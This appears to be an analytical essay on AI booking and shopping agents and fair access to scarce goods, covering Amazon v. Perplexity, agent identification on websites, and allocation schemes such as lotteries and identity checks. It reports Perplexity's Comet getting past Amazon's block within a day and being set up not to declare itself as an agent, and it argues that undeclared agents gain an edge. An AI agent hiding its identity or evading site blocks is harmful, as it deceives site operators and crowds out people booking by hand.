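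A deal doesn't make competition for scarce goods fairer. If Walmart offered 100 heavily discounted games consoles, its agreement with Meta could help Muse users get them before people who shop by hand, unless Walmart limited what agents may do.

If a company could enforce a ban on every agent, the ban would remove both the access gap and the capability gap on its site. But it would also bring back the older advantage of people who are free at 8 a.m.

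### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important court case about such bans concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Comet runs on the user's own computer and has an optional assistant that can shop on the user's behalf. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) said that Perplexity had once agreed to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms, but had then changed course.

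On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet. According to Amazon's complaint, Perplexity released a version that got past it within 24 hours (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Amazon sued in November. It said Perplexity had deliberately set up Comet not to identify its agent, and that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity had already called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

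In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity from Amazon customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered those accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the order on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). It overturned the order on 4 August, and on 10 September it refused Amazon's request for a rehearing.

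Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, the day after it blocked Muse. According to Constantin, the new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and in it Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December a judge had dismissed parts of the complaint but let Amazon's claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

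### Whether the visitor is the user or the company

The appeal depended on whether the customer or Perplexity accesses Amazon's computers when Comet's assistant shops there. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, it can be a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorisation. A customer is free to access her own Amazon account, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out. Perplexity may therefore have broken the law, but only if it is the one accessing the computers.

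Perplexity compares its assistant to an extension of the user. In court, it gave the example of a shopper whose Safari browser fills in her address and card details at the checkout, and argued that nobody would say Apple, which makes Safari, had entered Amazon's store. Amazon replied that Comet's assistant, unlike an ordinary browser, navigates the store autonomously, directed by Perplexity's servers. It also relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that connected to Facebook through its users' accounts. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that this ruling allows a platform to shut out another company even if users have shared their logins with that company.

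In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Smith, writing for three judges, agreed with Perplexity that the user is the one visiting Amazon's site. Perplexity's assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity access the site.

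But the court didn't rule that Amazon must admit agents, and in a footnote Smith leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Even if an agent is an extension of its user, a website can still refuse it, just as a museum can admit a visitor but not her tripod. And if an agent's actions count as its user's, then when the agent breaks the website's rules, the user has broken them too.

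In comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could bring claims against Perplexity's users if Perplexity isn't liable. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets quickly. He wonders whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would have left Ticketmaster with claims only against the brokers.

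Meta may have a weaker defence than Perplexity because Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's own machines contact Amazon's. The judges did not decide whether a company could count as the visitor in a case with different facts. Amazon has declined to say whether it will take legal action over Muse.

### How a website recognises an agent

Every browser sends a website a short label, called a user-agent string, that names the software making the request. A site's owner can list unwanted agents by name in a public file called robots.txt. In September 2026, Amazon used this file to tell 99 named agents to stay away from its entire site, according to Search Engine Journal. Muse wasn't among them, because Meta publishes no user-agent name for it and says Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity".

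These labels depend on honesty. A program can leave out its name or copy somebody else's, and nothing forces it to obey the file.

Signed requests solve the problem of copied names. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, a developer creates two matching digital keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Its agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one. An impostor that calls itself Muse can't produce Meta's signature. But the signature doesn't show which patient an agent is working for, so a clinic couldn't tell from the signatures whether five requests came from five people or one.

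Commerce protocols let an agent order by sending the shop a structured request instead of navigating pages designed for people. Google developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with Shopify, Walmart and others, and announced it in January 2026. It covers a purchase from product search to after-sales service. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, focuses on checkout and lets an agent pay with a token instead of the user's card details.

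These protocols work only where shops have adopted them. Juodis (2026), in *Agentic Commerce*, checked for them on the sites of ten companies that had announced support for UCP or ACP. Nine sites responded, but none had published the file that lists what a visiting agent can do. Some companies may offer the service only to chosen partners, or may not have finished building it.

Sites have to use clues to identify agents that don't declare themselves, such as requests that come from a data centre instead of a home, or that arrive every 0.4 seconds, as they did at Resy. An agent that browses slowly through an ordinary browser is harder to spot, though Amazon noticed both Comet and Muse.

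### The penalty for honest identification

Amazon says it wants agents to operate openly. But as Smith notes, the label Perplexity chose not to send would have let Amazon block Perplexity's assistant. Amazon also disallows OpenAI's and Google's named crawlers in its robots.txt file. A developer could reasonably conclude from these examples that a declared agent will be shut out of Amazon immediately, while an undeclared one can work until Amazon notices it.

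A small test by Juodis offers further evidence. A program that identified itself as an agent could read product pages at two of ten American retailers, while one that resembled an ordinary browser could read them at five. Three retailers blocked only the program that identified itself, and none blocked only the other. With so few retailers, a split this uneven would occur by chance a quarter of the time if identification made no difference. Juodis also works for a company that sells tools for collecting data from websites. The test looked at reading pages, which is easier than buying from them.

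Walmart was one of the three, despite its deal with Meta. Its site reported success but sent the self-identifying program a test page instead of the product. An agent that didn't recognise the test page could tell its user that nothing was available.

A ban that stops only honest agents may not even help people who book by hand. Imagine that 100 diners want ten tables. Twenty have agents that declare themselves, ten have agents that don't, and seventy book by hand. An agent always beats a person, and diners whose agents the restaurant blocks try by hand instead:

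| Restaurant's policy | Chance with a declared agent | Chance with an undeclared agent | Chance by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits all agents | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Blocks declared agents only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Blocks declared agents and catches half of the others | 5% | 53% | 5% |
| Blocks all agents | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the second row, the diners who use undeclared agents get every table under the ban, and the seventy who book by hand still get none. Those seventy gain only when the restaurant also catches undeclared agents.

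The share of undeclared agents a site has to catch to deter their use depends on how it treats declared ones. Suppose a diner has a 10% chance of getting a table by hand, a 40% chance with an undeclared agent that isn't caught, and no chance with one that is. If the restaurant blocks declared agents, it has to catch three-quarters of undeclared ones before diners do as well booking by hand. If it instead admits declared agents at a limited speed that gives their users a 30% chance, it only has to catch a quarter. But it would then favour diners with agents over those without, unless it also changed its booking rule so that speed no longer mattered.

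Paid licences can also give developers a reason to declare their agents. Yelp, for example, lets in agents that are declared and paid for. But a small developer that can't afford the licence still has to either stay off the site or hide that it's using an agent.

### People who look like bots

The harder a site tries to catch hidden agents, the more people it stops by mistake. If a restaurant's page has 1,000 visitors, 50 of them agents, a detector that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people would stop 45 agents and 19 people. Where agents are rarer, nearly all the flagged visitors would be human. Agents placed fewer than two in every million orders at Uber. A detector that caught all of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand human orders would stop more than 600 human orders for each agent order.

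Some British learner drivers say DVSA suspended them for searching by hand, so something like this may already have happened. Infobae reports complaints on Reddit that Google has blocked accounts connected to Muse for "suspicious activity". Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI safety, expects the blocks on agents to make browsing more annoying for everyone, as more sites ask visitors to prove they are human.

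Such tests are unlikely to affect everyone equally. A blind patient may not be able to solve a visual puzzle, and software designed around mouse use may flag someone who moves through a form with the keyboard. These people are also among those an agent could help most. At most shops, a false alarm delays a customer by a minute or two, but a patient at the clinic who has to prove at 8 a.m. that she is human may succeed a minute later and find that all ten appointments have gone.

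## Proposals for access that does not depend on the agent

A clinic doesn't have to distinguish agents from people if agents give their users no advantage. Access is agent-neutral when a person's chance of getting a scarce good does not depend on whether they have an agent or how good it is. For example, a booking rule is agent-neutral if a patient would have the same chance of an appointment with no agent, a free one or the best on sale, with her need, her preferences and everyone else's behaviour held constant. Both the access gap and the capability gap would then be zero.

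Agent-neutral access is a narrower requirement than fairness. A perfectly enforced ban on agents would satisfy it, even though the ban would favour people who are free at 8 a.m. Agent-neutral access also allows people's chances to differ for reasons other than their software, such as medical need. A nurse can still see a patient with chest pain before one with a rash.

A rule that removes the advantage of speed can still reward persistence, the number of attempts or the quality of an application, so each proposal has to be checked against all four.

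### Lotteries in use

The lotteries for American river permits do not reward speed. According to Hughes, people can enter at any time between 1 December and 31 January, for a fee of $6 to $16, and may request one trip per river each season. Someone who enters on the last evening has the same chance as someone whose software enters for the same date in the first second. At Dinosaur National Monument in 2020, about 8,000 entries competed for about 300 permits, so the average chance was a little under 4%.

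Lottery winners also came from less wealthy areas than the people who got leftover permits online, first come, first served. For the same trips, the share of college graduates was 1.9 percentage points lower in the lottery winners' zip codes. The leftover permits were released a few weeks after the lottery, but this delay is unlikely to explain the difference. Hughes tested whether richer people find it easier to settle their plans later by looking at Oregon's John Day River, which released half of its 2021 permits in March and half in May, both online and first come, first served. The May buyers didn't come from richer areas than the March buyers.

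But the river lotteries still depend partly on the agent, which can make sure that its user enters all nine. If the odds were 3.75% on each river, nine entries would give the user a 29% chance of at least one trip. A person without an agent can also enter all nine, but she has to know about them and remember the deadline. A joint lottery would remove this advantage. Each person would submit one entry, rank the rivers and win at most one trip. Clinics in the same city could share a draw in the same way.

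A joint lottery should also leave fewer unwanted permits, since nobody would win two trips and turn one down. At Dinosaur, 72% of the successful bookings outside the lottery were made in the first two hours of first-come, first-served online booking for leftover permits. Allocating those permits by a second draw would remove the advantage of booking quickly.

Hughes reports that some parks have switched from online reservations to lotteries because of concerns about fairness. Science Friday reported that Yosemite was starting to use a lottery for some campsites. But a lottery can award the right to book early rather than a site, and the winners may then race one another for the best sites.

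Hughes describes lotteries as equitable but probably very inefficient, because a permit is as likely to go to someone who barely wants it as to someone who has dreamed of the trip for years. Researchers have studied hybrids that auction some permits and allocate the rest by lottery. These would give more permits to people willing to pay, but some of them would win because they were richer rather than because they wanted the trip more.

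### Batches, waiting rooms and need

People fall ill throughout the year, so a clinic needs frequent draws. IPP's *Online appointment booking*, a French policy brief, proposes the batch system for foreigners who need appointments at prefectures. The main evidence for the proposal is still the Berlin experiment.

A batch system removes the reward for speed but can still reward persistence, because an agent can reliably enter every draw while a person may forget. The clinic could prevent this by keeping each request in the draw until the patient wins or withdraws it. A patient who asked once on Monday would then have the same chance by Sunday as one whose agent had applied every day. The clinic would also need to give winners a day or so to confirm, because a ten-minute deadline would again favour people whose agents monitor their messages.

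A draw could also reduce traffic, because there is little reason to check more often if doing so doesn't improve anyone's chance. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to platforms, an agent answering one user's query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person.

A randomised waiting room is a weaker remedy. Everyone who is on the ticket page when the sale opens gets a random place in the queue, and anyone who arrives later joins the end. Being a second faster no longer matters, but buyers still have to be on the page on time, so an agent still helps a bus driver who is at work. Without identity checks, the number of places a buyer holds matters even more. About 2,200 people visited Dinosaur's page on the day it issued 24 permits. If each had held one place in a random queue, each would have had about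 a 1% chance of a permit. A visitor whose agent opened ten sessions would have had about a 10% chance.

Allocation by need removes the advantage of speed, because a later request can move ahead of an earlier one. It also makes the patient's description more important, and an agent can improve or exaggerate it. The clinic can limit this by relying on evidence the agent doesn't write, such as a family doctor's referral or a nurse's examination. But patients without a family doctor would then need another way to show how ill they are.

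### Tying the good to a person

A draw is agent-neutral only if agents can't submit extra entries. India's railways have tried to limit bookings to verified people on a very large scale. Since 1 July 2025, users have had to verify themselves through Aadhaar, the national identity system, to book short-notice "Tatkal" tickets on the railways' website or app, according to a government answer to the Parliament of India. The railways also barred their authorised ticketing agents, which are businesses run by people, from booking when sales open.

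They later extended the check to station counters, where passengers must give a one-time code. By 4 December 2025 the counter check covered 211 trains. Tickets stayed available for longer on about 95% of 96 popular trains, according to The Free Press Journal's *Aadhaar-OTP Boosts Tatkal Fairness*.

If tickets take longer to sell out, a traveller who arrives a few minutes late has a better chance. But the figure doesn't show who got the tickets, and it comes from the government that introduced the check. The railways also deactivated 30.3 million suspicious accounts in 2025 and blocked 60.43 billion bot requests in the second half of that year, or about 330 million a day, according to the Ministry of Railways' *Aadhaar-Based Authentication, Multi-Layer Cybersecurity, and Anti-Fraud Measures* (2026). Those measures may explain part of the improvement.

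An identity check limits the volume of bookings, but it doesn't slow down an AI agent that books for its own verified user. Hughes concludes that policies against resale may not make access more equal, because the online race for river permits favoured richer areas even without resale.

Courty's *How to Get Rid of Ticket Bots?* proposes combining named tickets with a lottery. Fans enter a draw, and the venue checks the winners' names at the door. A fan who falls ill returns her ticket to a central exchange, which offers it at no more than face value to someone who lost the first draw. The exchange has to choose that person at random, because a seller who could pick the buyer could also arrange a secret payment. An agent gains nothing by watching for returned tickets, because speed doesn't affect who gets them.

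If each name check took ten seconds, a 20,000-seat arena with 40 entrances would need about 83 minutes to admit everyone. Courty would let artists choose whether to sell at market prices and allow resale, or sell cheaply under these rules.

### Proof of personhood

A clinic has to know who its patients are, but a ticket seller may only need to know that two entries come from two different people. A proof-of-personhood credential could show this without giving the seller their names. An issuer first checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. Her phone can then give each website a different code, which stays the same each time she returns. The ticket seller would recognise a second entry from her but couldn't match her code with the one she uses at a restaurant.

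Such a credential could also fill a gap in signed agent requests, where the signature identifies the developer but not the user. Pattison and colleagues suggest that on sites people may use anonymously, an agent should be able to prove that someone has authorised it without naming that person. Aadhaar already offers credentials that let people prove their identity without sharing their Aadhaar number or biometrics, according to Oneindia's *Over 2.5 Crore Aadhaar Numbers Deactivated After Deaths To Prevent Identity Fraud*.

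Most of the privacy risk arises when a person enrols. To prevent anyone from getting two credentials, the issuer has to compare each applicant with everyone already enrolled, often using official documents or biometrics such as iris scans. If the scans leak, people cannot change their eyes as they would a password. The issuer also has to keep the register up to date. India deactivated more than 25 million Aadhaar numbers after their holders died. Any number left active might have given someone an extra entry. Living people can also lend or sell their credentials, so a concert might still need checks at the door.

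A strict identity check could shut out people without documents. Suppose 100 patients compete for ten appointments and five can't prove who they are. Excluding those five raises everyone else's chance only from 10% to 10.5%, while theirs falls to zero.

Indian law forbids denying welfare benefits to eligible people because they lack an Aadhaar card or because authentication fails, and it allows other means of identification, according to UIDAI (2026), the agency that runs Aadhaar. A clinic could similarly let a social worker or a shelter vouch for a patient. Someone might abuse this to get a second entry, but inventing 900 patients would be much harder if each needed a social worker's signature.

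### Levelling the agents

A government could try to give people more equal agents instead of changing the booking rule. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", under which everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people had stronger ones or more of them. The idea treats agents as what Rawls called a primary good, something that helps people whatever they want from life. Sharp and colleagues leave open whether a government should provide the agent itself or subsidise private ones. They warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and make it hard to switch providers.

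If appointments go to whoever requests them first, a baseline agent could still lose every time to a faster paid one. It would be much more useful if appointments were assigned by random draw, since even a slow agent can submit one request before the deadline.

Pattison and colleagues also mention baseline services, an idea they attribute to Krier, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar capability. Matching agents this way makes most sense in bargaining, where a seller with a weak agent could refuse to negotiate with a strong one. A clinic that used matching would have to divide its appointments into pools. If 8 of its 40 patients had strong agents, 20 had weak ones and 12 had none, it could set aside 2 appointments for the first group, 5 for the second and 3 for the third. Patients in each group would then have an average chance of 25% of getting an appointment.

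But a strong agent could pass itself off as weak and win easily in the middle pool. The clinic would also have to keep measuring how fast each agent books. A single draw avoids both problems and gives all forty patients the same 25% chance.

### Equal budgets for unequal bidders

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes giving people's agents equal budgets of a virtual currency. The proposal is based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's thought experiment in which shipwrecked people divide an island's resources by auction. Each person gets the same number of clamshells to spend, and the bidding continues until nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own, a condition Dworkin called the envy test. Because everyone has the same amount to spend, people end up with different things only if they choose differently.

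Tomašev and colleagues describe a version in which agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority for their tasks. They also imagine two agents that want the same holiday accommodation. One lets the other have it in return for virtual currency, which it can later spend on something its user cares about more.

Bidders with equal budgets can still get unequal results if one has a better agent. Suppose everyone in a city gets 100 credits a month to bid for restaurant tables, the lowest winning bid is usually 20, and winners pay what they bid. Grace's agent has learned the usual price, so it bids 20 each time and gets her five tables. Hugo's weaker agent bids 33 each time and gets him three. Hugo would rather have Grace's five tables, so the result fails the envy test.

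A different payment rule would help. If every winner paid the lowest winning bid, Hugo would also pay 20 and could get five tables. But no payment rule can correct an agent's poor judgement about what its user will want. Hugo's agent might still spend all his credits in the first week, before he learned that his parents were visiting in the third.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better and that people without agents would need another arrangement. The city would also have to stop people from buying credits with money or claiming a second budget under another name, so the auction depends on identity checks too.

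Such an auction works poorly for medical appointments. Someone with a chronic illness might spend her whole budget on seeing doctors, while a healthy person could spend his on dinners. Dworkin dealt with illness separately, by imagining the insurance people would have bought before they knew how healthy they would be. A clinic can avoid the problem by allocating appointments according to need.

### Places for people without agents

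Some people will never use an agent, so a clinic could keep some appointments for those who phone or come in. Hughes notes that parks, by contrast, are rapidly replacing walk-up permits with online reservations, even for visits the next day.

Suppose that 32 of the clinic's 40 patients have agents and eight don't. The clinic releases eight appointments online and keeps two for callers. If only the eight people without agents call, everyone has a 25% chance of getting an appointment. If the 24 agent users who missed out online also have voice agents call, and all 32 callers are equally likely to get through, the eight have only about a 6% chance each. Their chances are lower still if the agents redial faster than they do.

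A receptionist could ask callers whether they are AI, but that only works if the agent answers honestly, and turning agents away could exclude a deaf patient who may need one to make the call. Accepting requests only in person would keep software out more reliably, but it would be hardest on people who are very ill, live far away or can't leave work.

Pattison and colleagues would allow some spaces to remain for people only, but they think users should generally be able to send an agent wherever they may go themselves. They think a site should restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and by the least restrictive means. By that standard, the clinic would do better to let people enter the same draw by phone or in person. A patient without internet access could ring at any time before the deadline and have the same chance as somebody with an agent. A voice agent that rang 200 times would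 still get its user only one entry, though the clinic would need enough staff or phone lines to stop repeated calls from blocking other patients.

### More of the good

None of these rules creates an eleventh appointment. Courty gives the example of a performer who adds shows until everyone in town has had a chance to attend. More supply helps under any rule, and it can also make agents matter less. Suppose again that ten of the clinic's forty patients have agents that always book first:

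| Appointments | First come, first served, with an agent | First come, first served, without | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| 20 | 100% | 33% | 50% |
| 30 | 100% | 67% | 75% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Patients without agents have a better chance in the race for 20 appointments than they had in the draw for 10. In practice, the improvement may be smaller, because people who had given up may start trying again.

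Supply is sometimes limited for good reasons. Parks restrict visitor numbers partly to protect plants and animals, so issuing more permits could damage the place people want to see. Other limits take years to lift, such as when a city needs more flats or a clinic has to train more doctors, and people need a fair allocation rule in the meantime.

### Which proposals remove which advantages

| Proposal | Speed | Persistence | Volume of attempts | Quality of application |
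|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw with one verified entry each | Removed | Removed if requests carry over | Removed within the draw, but not across separate draws | No effect on the chance |
| Randomised waiting room | Removed for people there at the start | Remains | Remains without identity checks | No effect on the chance |
| Allocation by need | Mostly removed | Reduced | Reduced | Remains, unless the evidence comes from someone else |
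| Identity check with first come, first served | Remains | Remains | Removed for each provider | No effect on the chance |
| Baseline agent for everyone | Reduced, but paid agents may be faster | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Agents matched by capability | Reduced within each pool | Reduced | Reduced only with identity checks | Reduced |
| Equal budgets | Mostly removed | Reduced | Limited by the budget | Replaced by skill at bidding |
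| Reserved phone or in-person places | Remains on the phone | Remains | Reduced if staff check identity | Little effect |
| More supply | Matters less | Matters less | Matters less | Matters less |

At the clinic, a nurse could first use referrals or examinations to identify urgent cases and set aside appointments for them. The remaining patients could enter a daily draw online, by phone or at the desk. Each would have one verified request, which would stay in the draw until they got an appointment or withdrew. Cancelled appointments would go into the next draw. This would make access to routine appointments very nearly agent-neutral, except that some patients might also apply to clinics outside the scheme. An agent could still help a patient get an urgent appointment by describing symptoms well.

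For a concert, Courty's lottery with named tickets and random reallocation would remove most of an agent's advantage. A fan's agent could still enter her for every night of a tour, unless the band held one draw for the whole tour and had her rank the dates. If the band refuses to check names at the door, the draw protects much less against people who enter under several identities and sell the tickets they win.

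A private landlord usually wants to choose the tenant, but he could do so without favouring the fastest replies. Suppose 200 equally suitable people apply for a flat and the landlord reads only 20 messages. If he waits three days and picks the 20 at random, each applicant has a 0.5% chance of getting the flat, whether she replied within a minute or on the third evening. If the flat is empty and the rent is €1,200 a month, waiting costs him about €120, so he may prefer to take the first good applicant. A short form asking for income and references would also make an agent's writing matter less, though the agent could still apply for every flat in the city.

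Jobs are the hardest case, because employers want to select on quality and an agent can imitate some signs of it. If an employer has 100 applicants whose letters look equally good, and 20 of them are well suited, she could draw ten names at random and give each person a supervised work trial without an agent. The ten would include at least one well-suited person about 90% of the time, so she would probably make a good hire. But each of the 20 well-suited applicants would have only a 10% chance of a trial. To raise that chance, she would have to pay for more trials or go back to using evidence that an agent can improve.
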